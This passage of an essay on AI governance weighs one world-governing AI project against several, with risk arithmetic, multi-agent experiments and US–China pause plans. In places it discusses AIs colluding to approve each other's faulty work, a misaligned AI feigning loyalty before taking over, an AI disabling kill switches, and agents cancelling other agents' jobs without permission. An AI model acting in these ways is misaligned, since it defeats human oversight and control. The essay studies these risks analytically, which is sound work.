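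This argument only works if a misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The commenter thinks it can, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. People are easy to kill and to threaten, and engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. If one developer built an aligned system and another built a misaligned one three months later, the head start might not help much. The commenter adds that 8% of US presidents have been assassinated. The assassinations are weak evidence, since the country survived each one, but the point about pandemics is much harder to answer.

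The same arithmetic applies to theft. In the commenter's example, which uses admittedly made-up numbers, a hacker might have a 50% chance of success against one central project. Against three projects, each attack might have only a 33% chance because the hacker's effort is divided, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. One of the paper's authors expected that the US government could strongly protect two to five projects, which would weaken this part of the argument.

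Both authors also objected to the urn argument itself. One replied that more projects mean more attempts at alignment, and was more worried about a misaligned singleton than about misaligned systems in a world that also had powerful aligned ones. The other compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has a solution, whereas two of the five developers have one and could use their aligned AI to test other companies' systems or to show that safe development is possible.

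The commenter doubted that this would be enough, because a company that shared its solution would give valuable secrets to competitors, and perhaps fewer than 500 people could check the technical argument that its AI was aligned. The author answered that others could defer to a regulator or a government safety institute. Overall, the author guessed that one good project would outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. This seems about right, although the paper came out in December 2024 and some of those years have already passed.

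The urn argument is strongest when there are many projects. A second project adds one draw but also provides the first possible check, while a 21st adds a draw and hardly any new protection. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) considers it much more likely that AGI development goes "existentially badly" if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can build it.

### All the eggs in one basket

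Bostrom says the danger of a bad singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket." Suppose a village sends its eggs to market, and each carrier has a 10% chance of falling and breaking their eggs. The village loses the same number of eggs on average whether one person carries them all or ten people carry a tenth each. But the chance of losing every egg, which is what matters for existential catastrophe, is 10% with one carrier and one in ten billion with ten, if they fall independently.

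The proverb applies poorly to failures that spread, though it does apply to those that stay where they happen, such as a dictatorship in one country. A misaligned AI that copies itself across the internet, or a virus designed with AI, would endanger every country no matter who made it.

A single project might also be more likely to fail, because it would have no competitors to expose its faults. Forethought thinks insiders would probably also find it easier to give a single project's AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of a small group. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that putting ultimate power in one organisation would encourage an intense struggle for control of it, which ruthless people would often win.

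*AI centralization and the One Ring* says that having several projects instead of one could spread power considerably, but that a small number of them might collude. Three companies that secretly colluded would provide about as much outside scrutiny as one.

### Whether AIs could check one another

If there were several advanced AI systems, people could use some to check the others. One system could review another's work, look for signs of deception, or argue against its advice before a human judge. This helps only if the reviewing system notices faults the other missed and has no reason to hide them. Systems of unrelated design are more promising than copies of the same model, because copies probably share blind spots and may cooperate more easily.

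AI systems from different companies may not be very independent of each other, since developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of 50 agents, all based on a GPT model, that had to choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

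Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. So agents built on one model can all make the same mistake, and models from other families can lean towards it too. Choosing a road is very different from deceiving a developer, but the result weakens the assumption that different AIs would fail independently.

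Collusion would be worse than a shared blind spot, because the systems would be deliberately approving each other's faulty work. Less human control might serve two misaligned AIs even if their goals were quite different, and they might agree to divide whatever they gained. Developers could make this harder by limiting how the systems communicate and by using reviewers from different sources. But a balance of power among AIs protects people only if at least one powerful system acts in their interest.

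A singleton could also use this method by having separate teams build several different designs. It might be tempted to save money by putting all its resources into whichever design worked best, but that would remove the check that having several designs provides.

### Two experiments on groups of agents

Adding agents does not automatically add safety, even when none of them works against the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model, for five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the two main tasks, a team had one project manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders.

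One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

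On the other task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety on its own, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave on another task. On ten consulting tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single Opus 4.1 agents did, but the gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

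Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a task for someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task, they explained part of the gap for Opus 4.7 and none of it for the other models.

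Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it. This weakens the case for having AIs check each other, but the reviewers were copies of the agents they reviewed, and reviewers of a different design might have done better.

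Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents working for different people who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. These are the average scores in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible result, when the separate agents could send messages:

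| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the remaining setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. When agents sharing the computing budget could not communicate, their scores fell to 7% and 2%. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything dropped from 66% to 10%. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did.

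But Paliskara and colleagues could often fix the problem without merging the agents. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. On the computing budget, groups of four and eight also did better than the coordinator when they had a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. No single remedy worked everywhere. In the group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, but requiring agents to read their messages before paying helped a lot.

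These results are not direct evidence for a world government. In both experiments the central agent or safety lead was trying to do its job, so neither tested what happens when the agent at the top is misaligned. The coordinator received every user's request, whereas a world government would have to find out what billions of people wanted, and some would mislead it. States also have long memories, secrets and armies, and they can punish one another for breaking a promise.

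The results still apply in two more limited ways. Teams with one manager and a common goal are more like departments of a single government than rival states, so a singleton could also suffer from diffusion of responsibility. And the remedies worked partly because the researchers could impose them on every agent, whereas no one can make every country sign a treaty containing similar rules.

### When one project is safer than two

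Suppose two AI projects each have a 10% chance of failing independently, and when only one fails, the other has a probability c of containing it. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 1% + 18% × (1 − c), which ranges from 19% if any single failure is fatal (c = 0) to 1% if catastrophe requires both to fail (c = 1). It equals the 10% risk of a single project when c is 50%. Two projects are therefore safer than one only if a working system would usually contain a failed one.

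Correlation between the failures reduces the difference in risk between one project and two but does not move this break-even point. If c is 90%, the risk with two projects is 2.8% when failures are independent and 6.4% when their correlation is 0.5.

The break-even point changes if the number of projects affects how careful each one is. If a lone developer, free of competition, had only a 5% chance of failing, a second project would have to contain failures at least 78% of the time to be worth having. If a lone developer with no outside critics had a 15% chance of failing, the second project would have to contain failures only 22% of the time.

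The chance of containing a catastrophe depends on its kind. It is probably lowest for an engineered pandemic, since a country with excellent AI could not easily contain a virus that another had released. It should be higher for a dictatorship, as long as the dictator cannot conquer everyone else. For AI takeover, it depends on how far ahead the misaligned system is and whether attack is easier than defence. The case for a single project rather than several is therefore strongest when the main concern is weapons and misuse, and weakest when it is tyranny.

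Several projects could also operate under a single licensing body, as Forethought suggests. This would remove the unilateralist's curse while keeping the outside experts and different designs that help catch mistakes. But the licensing body could also fail, so the projects would need enough independence to expose its failures.

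## Whether a singleton could delay dangerous AI, and for how long

A singleton could require licences for AI projects worldwide and refuse to grant any. No company or country has that power today, so anyone who stops now delays dangerous AI only until somebody else catches up.

The time before other developers catch up is short. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) writes that if the race continued without them, companies that take alignment seriously could pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company, and he gives two months and six months as example leads. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, give estimates for governments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think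 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

No outside rival could overtake a singleton, so its delay of dangerous AI would end only if it changed its mind, lost control or failed to notice a secret project.

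### What a patient singleton could do

Bostrom thinks a singleton could keep humanity safe with no more than today's technology. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which a singleton's capabilities pass if they would eventually let it settle and re-engineer a large part of the reachable universe, assuming it is patient, understands existential risk and faces no intelligent opponents. Bostrom thinks humanity's present capabilities pass this threshold. A wise singleton could postpone machine intelligence, synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies while it improved safer things, such as education and collective decision-making. It could go slowly because natural threats, such as asteroids, are unlikely to destroy humanity in the meantime.

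On this view, humanity lacks only unity and wisdom, and forming a singleton would provide unity but not wisdom. An impatient ruler could still rush his own AI project after banning all others.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking humanity may need such an authority. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, or solve coordination problems among themselves. People's motives also vary so much that a few would wreck civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

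Bostrom describes a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would use one, so survival would require "preventive policing" that stopped nearly all would-be attackers before they acted. If a new weapon let a state destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, the danger would come from governments, and the remedy would be effective global governance. For the hardest cases, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI systems and human officers watch for signs of weapon-making. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyranny.

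A ban on dangerous AI might need global governance at first and policing of individuals later. As long as only enormous data centres can train such systems, agreement among a few governments could be enough. If home computers could ever train them, enforcing the ban would require monitoring the people who own home computers.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The hazard rate, h, is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. Risk builds up over the years as it does over independent projects, so the probability of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

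| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Cutting the annual hazard from 1% to 0.1% reduces the risk over 50 years from about 40% to about 5%. But 500 years at 0.1% carries almost the same risk as 50 years at 1%. A low hazard therefore gives humanity more time, which is useful only if something makes the world safer during that time.

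How much a singleton reduces the risk also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a singleton keeps the annual hazard at 0.1%, but each year has a 2% chance of breaking up into rival powers, after which the hazard rises to 1%. The 50-year risk is then about 18%, nearly four times what it would be if the singleton were certain to survive.

For AI, waiting makes sense if researchers use the time to make the eventual system safer. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence today carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that 20 years of research would lower this to 10%. With a yearly hazard of 0.1% during the wait, the total risk is 12%, so waiting is clearly better. With a yearly hazard of 1%, the total is 26%, so waiting gains very little. If the research lowered the risk only to 25%, waiting at a 1% hazard would give a total of 39%, which is worse than building the system at once.

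Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the hazard lowers it. With a 70% chance of success and a 1% annual hazard, research must add more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. A singleton that prevented war between great powers would lower the hazard, so waiting would remain worthwhile with slower research than in a divided world.

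### Whether the danger would stay low

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the danger is unusually high now but will later fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* how much depends on this belief. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk, r, so the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r centuries, or four centuries if the risk is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk raises that figure to five. The gain is only one century whatever the value of r, because the danger returns when the century ends.

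Protecting humanity for one century has astronomical value only if the risk then falls steeply and stays low for a very long time. Thorstad is unconvinced by several reasons to expect this, including economic growth, greater wisdom and the settlement of space.

A singleton would help in one respect, because it would remove the rivalry behind arms races and great-power wars. But it could still make mistakes of its own, and a real world government might not be as secure as Bostrom's definition requires. If a world state looked secure for 80 years and then split in a civil war, it would have delayed dangerous AI for only 80 years.

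That might still be enough, because a delay has to last only until people know how to build AI safely, whereas Thorstad's argument is about the value of the very long future. Governments have often kept control of their own territory for several decades, so hoping for a few decades of low hazard is much more modest than hoping for permanent safety. After that, any lasting safety would have to come from the aligned AI or from the singleton's successors, and Thorstad's challenge would apply fully to them.

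### How Plan A would enforce a delay

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, illustrates in detail what enforcing a delay involves, though it would not create a singleton. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

Enforcement begins with the supply of AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make. According to the Astral Codex Ten post on the plan, the two governments would order these firms to deliver only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They would then move the chips to licensed "whitesites" that the other side could audit.

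Companies could still train and sell AI at these sites, but only below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

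The AI Futures Project expects the search to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government secretly training military AI on those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

The estimate depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. In a later post, the AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The post's best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If that rule also applied to secret projects, one with 5% of the chips instead of 1.5% would move about two and a half times as fast, and a decade would shrink to about four years.

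Smuggling suggests that the hidden share could be larger. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still get there, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. A manufacturer's sales records may therefore list the wrong owner. Inspectors could still find smuggled chips in a large data centre, but a government planning to cheat would presumably scatter them.

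Inspectors must also know what the chips they find are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that companies log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes into making AI more capable. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating during a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is four times Plan A's estimate of the share of chips inspectors would miss, so misuse of declared chips might be a bigger problem than hidden chips.

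Tools for verifying AI workloads do not work yet. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again, so countries would give up much less by signing a treaty.

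A singleton would need most of the monitoring equipment that a treaty between states would need, since companies and officials could cheat their own government too. But it could send inspectors anywhere without another state's consent, and no foreign government could end its rules by withdrawing.

### If the deal broke down

Treaties between rivals often fail. The Astral Codex Ten post points out that the START and New START nuclear arms treaties lasted decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A failed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before, because the plan restrains software while letting hardware grow.

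Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster the race would be in the scenario, where the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project puts the speed-up per tenfold increase at between 3.5 and 8 times, which would make the 2040 explosion last between two and a half days and two hours. These figures are very rough because they apply the same rule across a 10,000-fold increase, but even the slowest explosion would leave almost no time to respond.

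Banned software techniques would build up as well. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and the participating countries then decide which techniques are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could use all the banned techniques at once.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If either country cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking the cheater's home territory.

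Forethought doubts that this would work, because detecting the violation or destroying the data centres might take days, and by then the cheater could have finished its best model or copied it elsewhere. A third power would make it harder still. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

The most serious doubt is whether a government would actually punish a cheater. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the honest country from punishing the cheater, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres would also have to be destroyed, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy.

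China would have another reason to hesitate. By Forethought's account, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. After the destruction, each country would have only its reserve of chips, and China's reserve would be a tenth of America's.

The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for example because its economy depended less on AI chips. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres without human approval after a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy before anyone could check it.

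A simpler remedy is to limit hardware. Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first and letting software advance slowly, because countries could easily add computing power later but would be very reluctant to destroy it. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that reason in a form people cannot follow.

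A singleton could choose either approach without threatening to destroy anything, since it would have no rival to deter. It would still have reason to keep its stock of chips small, because if it split apart, each fragment would inherit some of the chips, and the new rivals would have no agreement to inspect one another.

### Stopping altogether

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would halt all frontier AI progress indefinitely, for at least a few years. Versions of the plan differ in their conditions for resuming, such as progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, uploading human minds or enhancing human intelligence.

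The choice of condition could greatly change the length of the halt. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested using the time to make people much more intelligent, since they might then find options that nobody sees now. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the whole world's intelligence that much was almost impossible in less than 30 years and unlikely even in 60. Over 30 years, a yearly hazard of 0.1% adds up to a total risk of 3%, and a yearly hazard of 1% to 26%, so this version of Plan S would suit a world that was already fairly safe in other ways.

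Scher and colleagues' agreement describes a similar halt in more legal detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. People could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which could take decades.

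Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on chips would make it slow and expensive to break the limit on training in secret.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change its limits. This would give the halt a decision-making body, which Plan A lacks, and the coalition would pressure countries that refused to join. For AI alone, the arrangement would resemble a singleton more than Plan A does. But the council would have power only while its two leading members agreed, and each would keep verifying the other's compliance independently.

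### Why a ban becomes harder to enforce

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would fall below Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 10^22 in less than seven years. The council could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller computers. Chips also improve, so a fixed number of operations becomes cheaper to perform. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, this progress is one of the main limits on a delay, because once a university's equipment could train dangerous AI, no country could be confident that its rival was not hiding a few such machines.

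Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as large-scale training, drawing on countries' experience with secrecy about nuclear and chemical weapons. One commenter on Plan A criticised it for not going this far. The commenter argued that if researchers can share ideas freely, they will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. The commenter wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearance and make it a serious crime to share the results, which is almost the opposite of Plan A's rule that research must be public.

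One reply was that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms. Another commenter thought that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so controls on data centres would also slow research. The author who responded thought that restricting communication between researchers would have some benefit, but would also harm free speech and make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. The author was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them, and conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

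Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The original commenter agreed that this would be very bad and was defending secrecy mainly as a way to gain time. A singleton would have an advantage here because it could keep a dangerous discovery secret without sharing it with a rival, but it would still have to stop its own scientists from leaking or using the discovery.

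Political support for a ban can also fade, especially if the ban works and no disaster happens. Forethought notes that presidents change and that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. A singleton would face no foreign pressure to resume development, but its own citizens would still want AI's benefits.

### Where US–China talks stand

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and had announced a few general principles. After a summit in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account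 that AI should remain "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

These steps could make an accidental war less likely and help each country learn from the other's failures. But they do not yet delay dangerous AI, because none of them involves counting chips, lets one country inspect the other's data centres, or limits what anyone may train.

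Whether China would accept a stricter deal depends partly on who it thinks is winning. Plan A expects China to agree because it would otherwise lose the race. The LessWrong critic thinks China may not see itself as losing, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A Plan A author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

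### What delay would cost

Delaying AI prolongs exposure to other dangers. The Astral Codex Ten post lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, "mirror life" (artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules), and slower problems such as falling birth rates. Advanced AI might help with all of these. The post argues that each year of alignment work lowers the risk from AI while these other risks add up, until further delay does more harm than good, probably after some decades. A singleton could wait longer because it would not face nuclear war between states, but it would be just as exposed to pandemics and falling birth rates.

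The surveillance needed to enforce a ban could also outlast the reason for it. The LessWrong critic says Plan A would let governments read most of what people send to AI systems. By the critic's account, providers could promise not to record users' requests on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s could run without that promise. Full privacy might therefore cover about a millionth of the total. If people used AI for nearly all their work and planning, a government that could read their requests could watch every business and political campaign.

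The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that many AI companies in many countries would make abuse harder. The author added that only Plan S could seriously claim to be less worrying on surveillance. Another commenter objected that any plan that gives a group the power to restrain AI has a close variant that also entrenches the group, and that the group would always prefer that variant. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would create some authoritarian risk, but they believe the present course creates more.

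The risk of tyranny would be greatest under a singleton, because no outside power could check it, and would grow with the length of the ban. In the early years, inspectors could visit a limited number of large buildings and leave ordinary people alone. If training kept getting cheaper, they would need to inspect universities, then offices, then homes, and the ban would eventually require something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Slowing progress in chips and algorithms would postpone that point, but would require restricting more kinds of research.

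A government that had surveillance powers because of the danger from AI would also have a reason never to announce that the danger had passed. Versions of Plan S set conditions in advance for resuming AI development, which would make it harder for the government to keep claiming that the danger remained, provided that someone outside the government could check whether the conditions had been met.

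## How the way a singleton forms affects the risk

A world government that forms before advanced AI can still choose how cautiously to build it, while one that gains its power through AI has already made most of those choices. A single estimate of P(catastrophe | singleton) would combine these two different cases.

A singleton could form in four main ways:

| Route | Risk of AI takeover when the singleton forms | Other main dangers |
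|---|---|---|
| Agreement before advanced AI | Nearly all still to come | Tyranny, or a later break-up |
| Conquest | Still to come, or partly past if AI made the conquest possible | War, then tyranny |
| A leading AI project becomes a world government in practice | Mostly past | Sabotage, war, then tyranny |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | The takeover has happened | None that matter by comparison |

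### Agreement and conquest

An agreement before advanced AI offers the best protection against AI takeover, but it would be hard to reach. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous atomic activities under the control of an international authority. A world state would require governments to give up far more. But governments that join voluntarily, unlike defeated countries, can insist on limits to the new state's power before they sign.

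Conquering the world without advanced AI would require defeating several nuclear powers, and the war could itself end civilisation. A conqueror who somehow won would be as free to delay AI as a world government formed by treaty, but would have much less reason to share power.

AI might make conquest less bloody. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner from October 2025, briefly considers how a superintelligence serving an American ruler might defeat China. The AI would have to neutralise the Chinese AI project and undermine nuclear deterrence, perhaps by attacking missile sites with hard-to-detect drones, intercepting missiles in flight or hacking the systems that control them. One missed submarine could still destroy several cities, so the ruler would need to be extremely confident in the AI's plan.

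### The first AGI project as a world government

A singleton could also form without anyone planning a conquest. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government.

Their argument starts with the question of whom the AGI obeys. The project must decide how its AGI should behave, and would probably write this down in a constitution or "model specification". No document covers every case, and somebody must have the authority to amend it. The most obvious solution is to give the project's governing board final authority. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and, by default, every later system that the AGI builds.

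If an intelligence explosion then gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, the project chooses what to do with it. It might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders. But because the project could decide whether other countries keep their independence, it would be a world government in practice.

How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion. Speed determines how much a lead matters. If AI makes progress 20 times faster than usual, a three-month lead is equivalent to five years of progress at the usual rate. Scale matters because an explosion that stopped slightly above human ability would let rivals catch up before anyone could dominate them. Concentration means how little the project depends on outsiders, such as foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines.

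MacAskill and Hadshar say only that current evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion. That is a good reason to plan for such an explosion, but it doesn't make a world government the likely result of building AGI first.

This route requires alignment to have worked, so a human-led world government can form this way only after its AI has stayed under control through much of the most dangerous period.

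Consider 100 worlds in which one project gains a decisive lead. Suppose that its AI seizes control in 25 of them. In the other 75 the project becomes a world government, but in 5 of these the AI was only pretending to be loyal and takes over later. Once the world government exists, the risk of AI takeover is 5 in 75, or about 7%. Measured from the start, it is 30%. (Counting the misaligned AIs as singletons too would push the conditional figure up instead.)

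The world government could not have prevented the first 25 takeovers, because it did not yet exist. It could still reduce the remaining risk, for instance by stopping anyone else from building a misaligned system.

### A multilateral and temporary project

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a project that might end up ruling the world would be better run by a government than a company, and by several governments than one. Company boards weren't designed to hold political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If several governments ran the project and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

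A coalition could include every country in the chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. Outsiders would then find it harder to restrain the project, so a coalition is more likely to produce a singleton, even though it is also the best guard against a dictator.

The two authors favour a coalition of democracies over a global project, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global one. They also argue that most of the gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most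 likely to join. But the multiplication is a poor measure of legitimacy, because billions of people would have no vote in the government that ruled them.

Their arrangement would be temporary, so that countries could design a permanent one later with the help of AGI. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

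A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The draft is based on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim rules. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The arrangement would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first.

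The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

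These safeguards would work best before superintelligence exists. Afterwards, a government that had secretly secured the AI's loyalty could presumably have it disable the kill switches or persuade the other members not to use them. The project's leaders would also have to give up, on schedule, more power than anyone has ever held. Forethought acknowledges that an international project might be slow, incompetent and harder to protect from spies. Davidson and Hadshar mainly object to a single Western project because it would concentrate power. That objection applies here too, though less strongly if nine governments really share control.

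### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. With AGI, however, a country can spend its output on more machine workers, which produce more output, so growth may keep accelerating as the economy expands. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with k = 1/6,000 and time in years, the larger economy's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 67% after 50 years, 86% after 90 and 98% after 99. With a larger k, the same shift would take much less time.

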